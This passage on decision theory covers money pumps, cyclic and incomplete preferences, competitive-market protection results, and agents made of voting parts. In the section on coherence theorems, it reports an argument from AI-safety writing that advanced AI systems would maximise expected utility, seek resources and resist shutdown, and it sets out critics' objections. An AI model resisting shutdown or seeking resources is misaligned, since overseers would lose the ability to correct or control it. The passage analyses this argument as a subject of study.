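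The disagreement with Gustafsson is therefore about whether the reasons for each of Fred's preferences are more convincing than the claim that rational people never pay for what they could keep for free. If they are, the pump shows only that being rational can cost money. If the claim is more convincing, at least one of Fred's reasons must be weaker than it looks.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the agent returns to where they began. Edward gives an example of what Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit (1988) called external cyclicity. A princess must choose between two of three princes and always picks the one who would win a boxing match between them. Prince A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A, so her choices form a cycle. But she values picking the stronger of the two on offer, so being engaged to A when the alternative was B is different to her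 from being engaged to A when the alternative was C. If she pays to switch from A to C, then to B, and then back to A, she gets something she wanted with each payment.

This defence works only if the agent cares which option they rejected. The rock-paper-scissors agent cannot use it, because rock is worth the same to them whatever they gave up to get it.

### Whether markets protect such agents

A money pump requires a trader who controls the offers. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces their endowment, even if a monopolist could have exploited them. The theorem is about consumers whose preferences change over time, and it assumes that these preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that the benefit of consumption on each day does not depend on consumption on other days.

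*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example with three days. Each day, the consumer gives full weight to that day's consumption and half weight to each later day's. On day 1, they therefore care equally about days 2 and 3, but on day 2 they care twice as much about day 2 as about day 3. They do not foresee this change. The table shows what happens when they start with 3, 2 and 1 units for the three days.

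| | With a single trader | In a competitive market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After trading on day 1 | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After trading on day 2 | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The single trader first helps the consumer spread consumption evenly over days 2 and 3, then helps them undo it, and takes a share each time. The consumer ends up with less on every day. In the competitive market the consumer also changes their mind, but loses nothing because other traders offer better terms.

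This consumer has transitive preferences on each day, so the theorem does not directly cover someone whose preferences are cyclic all along. A calculation suggests that fixed prices would protect them too. Suppose rock costs £5, paper £6 and scissors £8, and anyone can buy or sell at these prices. Swapping rock for paper costs £1 and paper for scissors £2, but swapping scissors for rock returns £3. The price differences around any cycle add up to zero. To make a profit, a trader would have to sell rock for more than they pay for it, and a competitor could then offer a better deal.

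The protection has limits. If each swap has a cost, such as postage, a shortsighted agent who keeps going round the cycle loses money even though nobody profits. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that with transaction costs, money-losing trades are plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour. The agent with a cycle who faces three offers judges their future behaviour correctly and still pays, but in that case a single trader controls the whole series of offers.

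Competition can also leave people worse off without pumping them. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer has the same changing preferences but foresees the change. They start with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3. Because they give extra weight to the present, they consume half a unit more on day 1, and on day 2 they leave only one unit for day 3. They end up with 3, 2 and 1, as they would without foresight. By their preferences on each of the three days, this is worse than what they started with, although the total is still six.

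The theorem's protection applies only in equilibrium, and an equilibrium may not exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences change over time, perfect foresight can be incompatible with market-clearing prices. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* has a similar protection result that replaces time separability with a different condition on consumers, effective consistency.

These results matter for two inferences that Laibson says economists draw from money pumps. The first is that consumers with unusual preferences go bankrupt and so play little part in the economy. The second is that such preferences must be rare, because economists rarely observe the self-defeating trades they would lead to. Neither inference follows if competition prevents those trades.

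### Coherence theorems and incomplete preferences

Some writers on AI safety use coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They claim that certain theorems show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that an advanced system would maximise expected utility, because it would avoid such strategies. Many add that it would then probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

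Critics object that no theorem establishes this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from their four axioms, but it does not involve dominated strategies or explain why an agent would satisfy the axioms. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, though it also derives probabilities from preferences. Dutch book theorems do show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but the fault lies in the agents' beliefs. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

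Money-pump arguments come closer to supporting the prediction, but they rely on assumptions about rational choice, such as that only the outcomes still within reach matter. They also aim to show what a rational agent should prefer. To predict what an AI system will prefer, we would need a further reason to think that training or competition removes exploitable preferences. In a LessWrong essay about repairing inconsistent preferences, niplav observes that existing AI systems usually have no built-in utility function and appear inconsistent.

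The critics' main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and a £1 discount on either would not give them one. They might swap the sea for the mountains, and then the mountains for the same week by the sea at £1 more. But their preferences don't require them to do this, and they can avoid it with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

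If their strict preferences are transitive and they know what offers are coming, this policy never requires them to act against a preference. Suppose it did, so that after turning down X they must choose C over B because B is worse than X, although they prefer B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than X. So everything ahead of them was worse than X when they turned it down, and with foresight they would have taken X.

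This defence does not extend to cycles, because the proof uses transitivity. If the agent with rock follows the policy and refuses the first two of the three offers, they have turned down scissors. The policy then requires them to refuse paper at the third offer, because paper is worse than scissors. This saves them £1, but leaves them with rock when they prefer paper. Gustafsson considers it irrational to stick to a plan against one's own preference in this way.

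An agent with cyclic preferences is still vulnerable to the money pump if some of their other preferences are incomplete. The pump uses only the strict preferences in the cycle and the preference for rock over scissors even after paying £1. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity, however, assumes completeness. The money pump is therefore more convincing against cycles than against preferences that are intransitive but acyclic, like those of the person with three job offers.

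An agent who accepts the argument still has to decide which preference to give up. niplav looks for the consistent ranking that changes as few comparisons as possible. Rock-paper-scissors has three equally good answers, since reversing any one preference breaks the cycle.

### Agents made of several parts

An agent might consist of several parts, each with its own transitive preferences, like a committee or a person weighing several criteria. Whether the agent's overall preferences have gaps or cycles depends on how it combines the preferences of its parts.

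If the agent acts only when all its parts agree, its strict preferences are transitive but incomplete, and the policy above protects it. It may still have a reason to complete its preferences. Suppose it has two parts, and tomorrow one of two offers will arrive with equal probability. One offer benefits the first part by 3 and harms the second by 1, and the other does the reverse. If the agent waits, one part will veto whichever offer arrives. But today each part expects to gain 1 from a commitment to accept either offer, so both would agree to it. The commitment has to be binding, because tomorrow the losing part will want to withdraw.

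If the agent goes by majority vote, it can have cycles. Gustafsson mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers whatever most people prefer, and so takes on the majority's cycle as their own. Suppose an agent has three parts with these rankings:

- Part 1: rock, scissors, paper
- Part 2: scissors, paper, rock
- Part 3: paper, rock, scissors

Each part would pay £1 for an object it ranks higher. The agent has rock and receives the same three offers as before. At the third offer, parts 2 and 3 would vote for paper. At the second, parts 1 and 2 would vote for scissors to avoid getting paper. At the first, parts 1 and 3 therefore vote to pay £1 and keep rock. All three parts would rather have kept rock for free.

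No part of the agent has made a mistake. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Brian Hedden uses this comparison to defend individuals who fall for money pumps. Gustafsson answers that the prisoner's dilemma arises because the players want different things, whereas a single person wants the same thing at each stage of the pump and should be able to coordinate. But the parts of this agent do want different things, so a pump can show that majority voting leaves them worse off without showing that any of them is irrational.

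The parts could avoid the loss with an enforceable agreement to refuse all three offers, which each of them would prefer to paying. Without enforcement, parts 2 and 3 would break the agreement at the last offer. If the parts draw an object from the maximal lottery, they still need an enforceable rule against voting again, because two of the three will prefer the same alternative to whichever object they draw.
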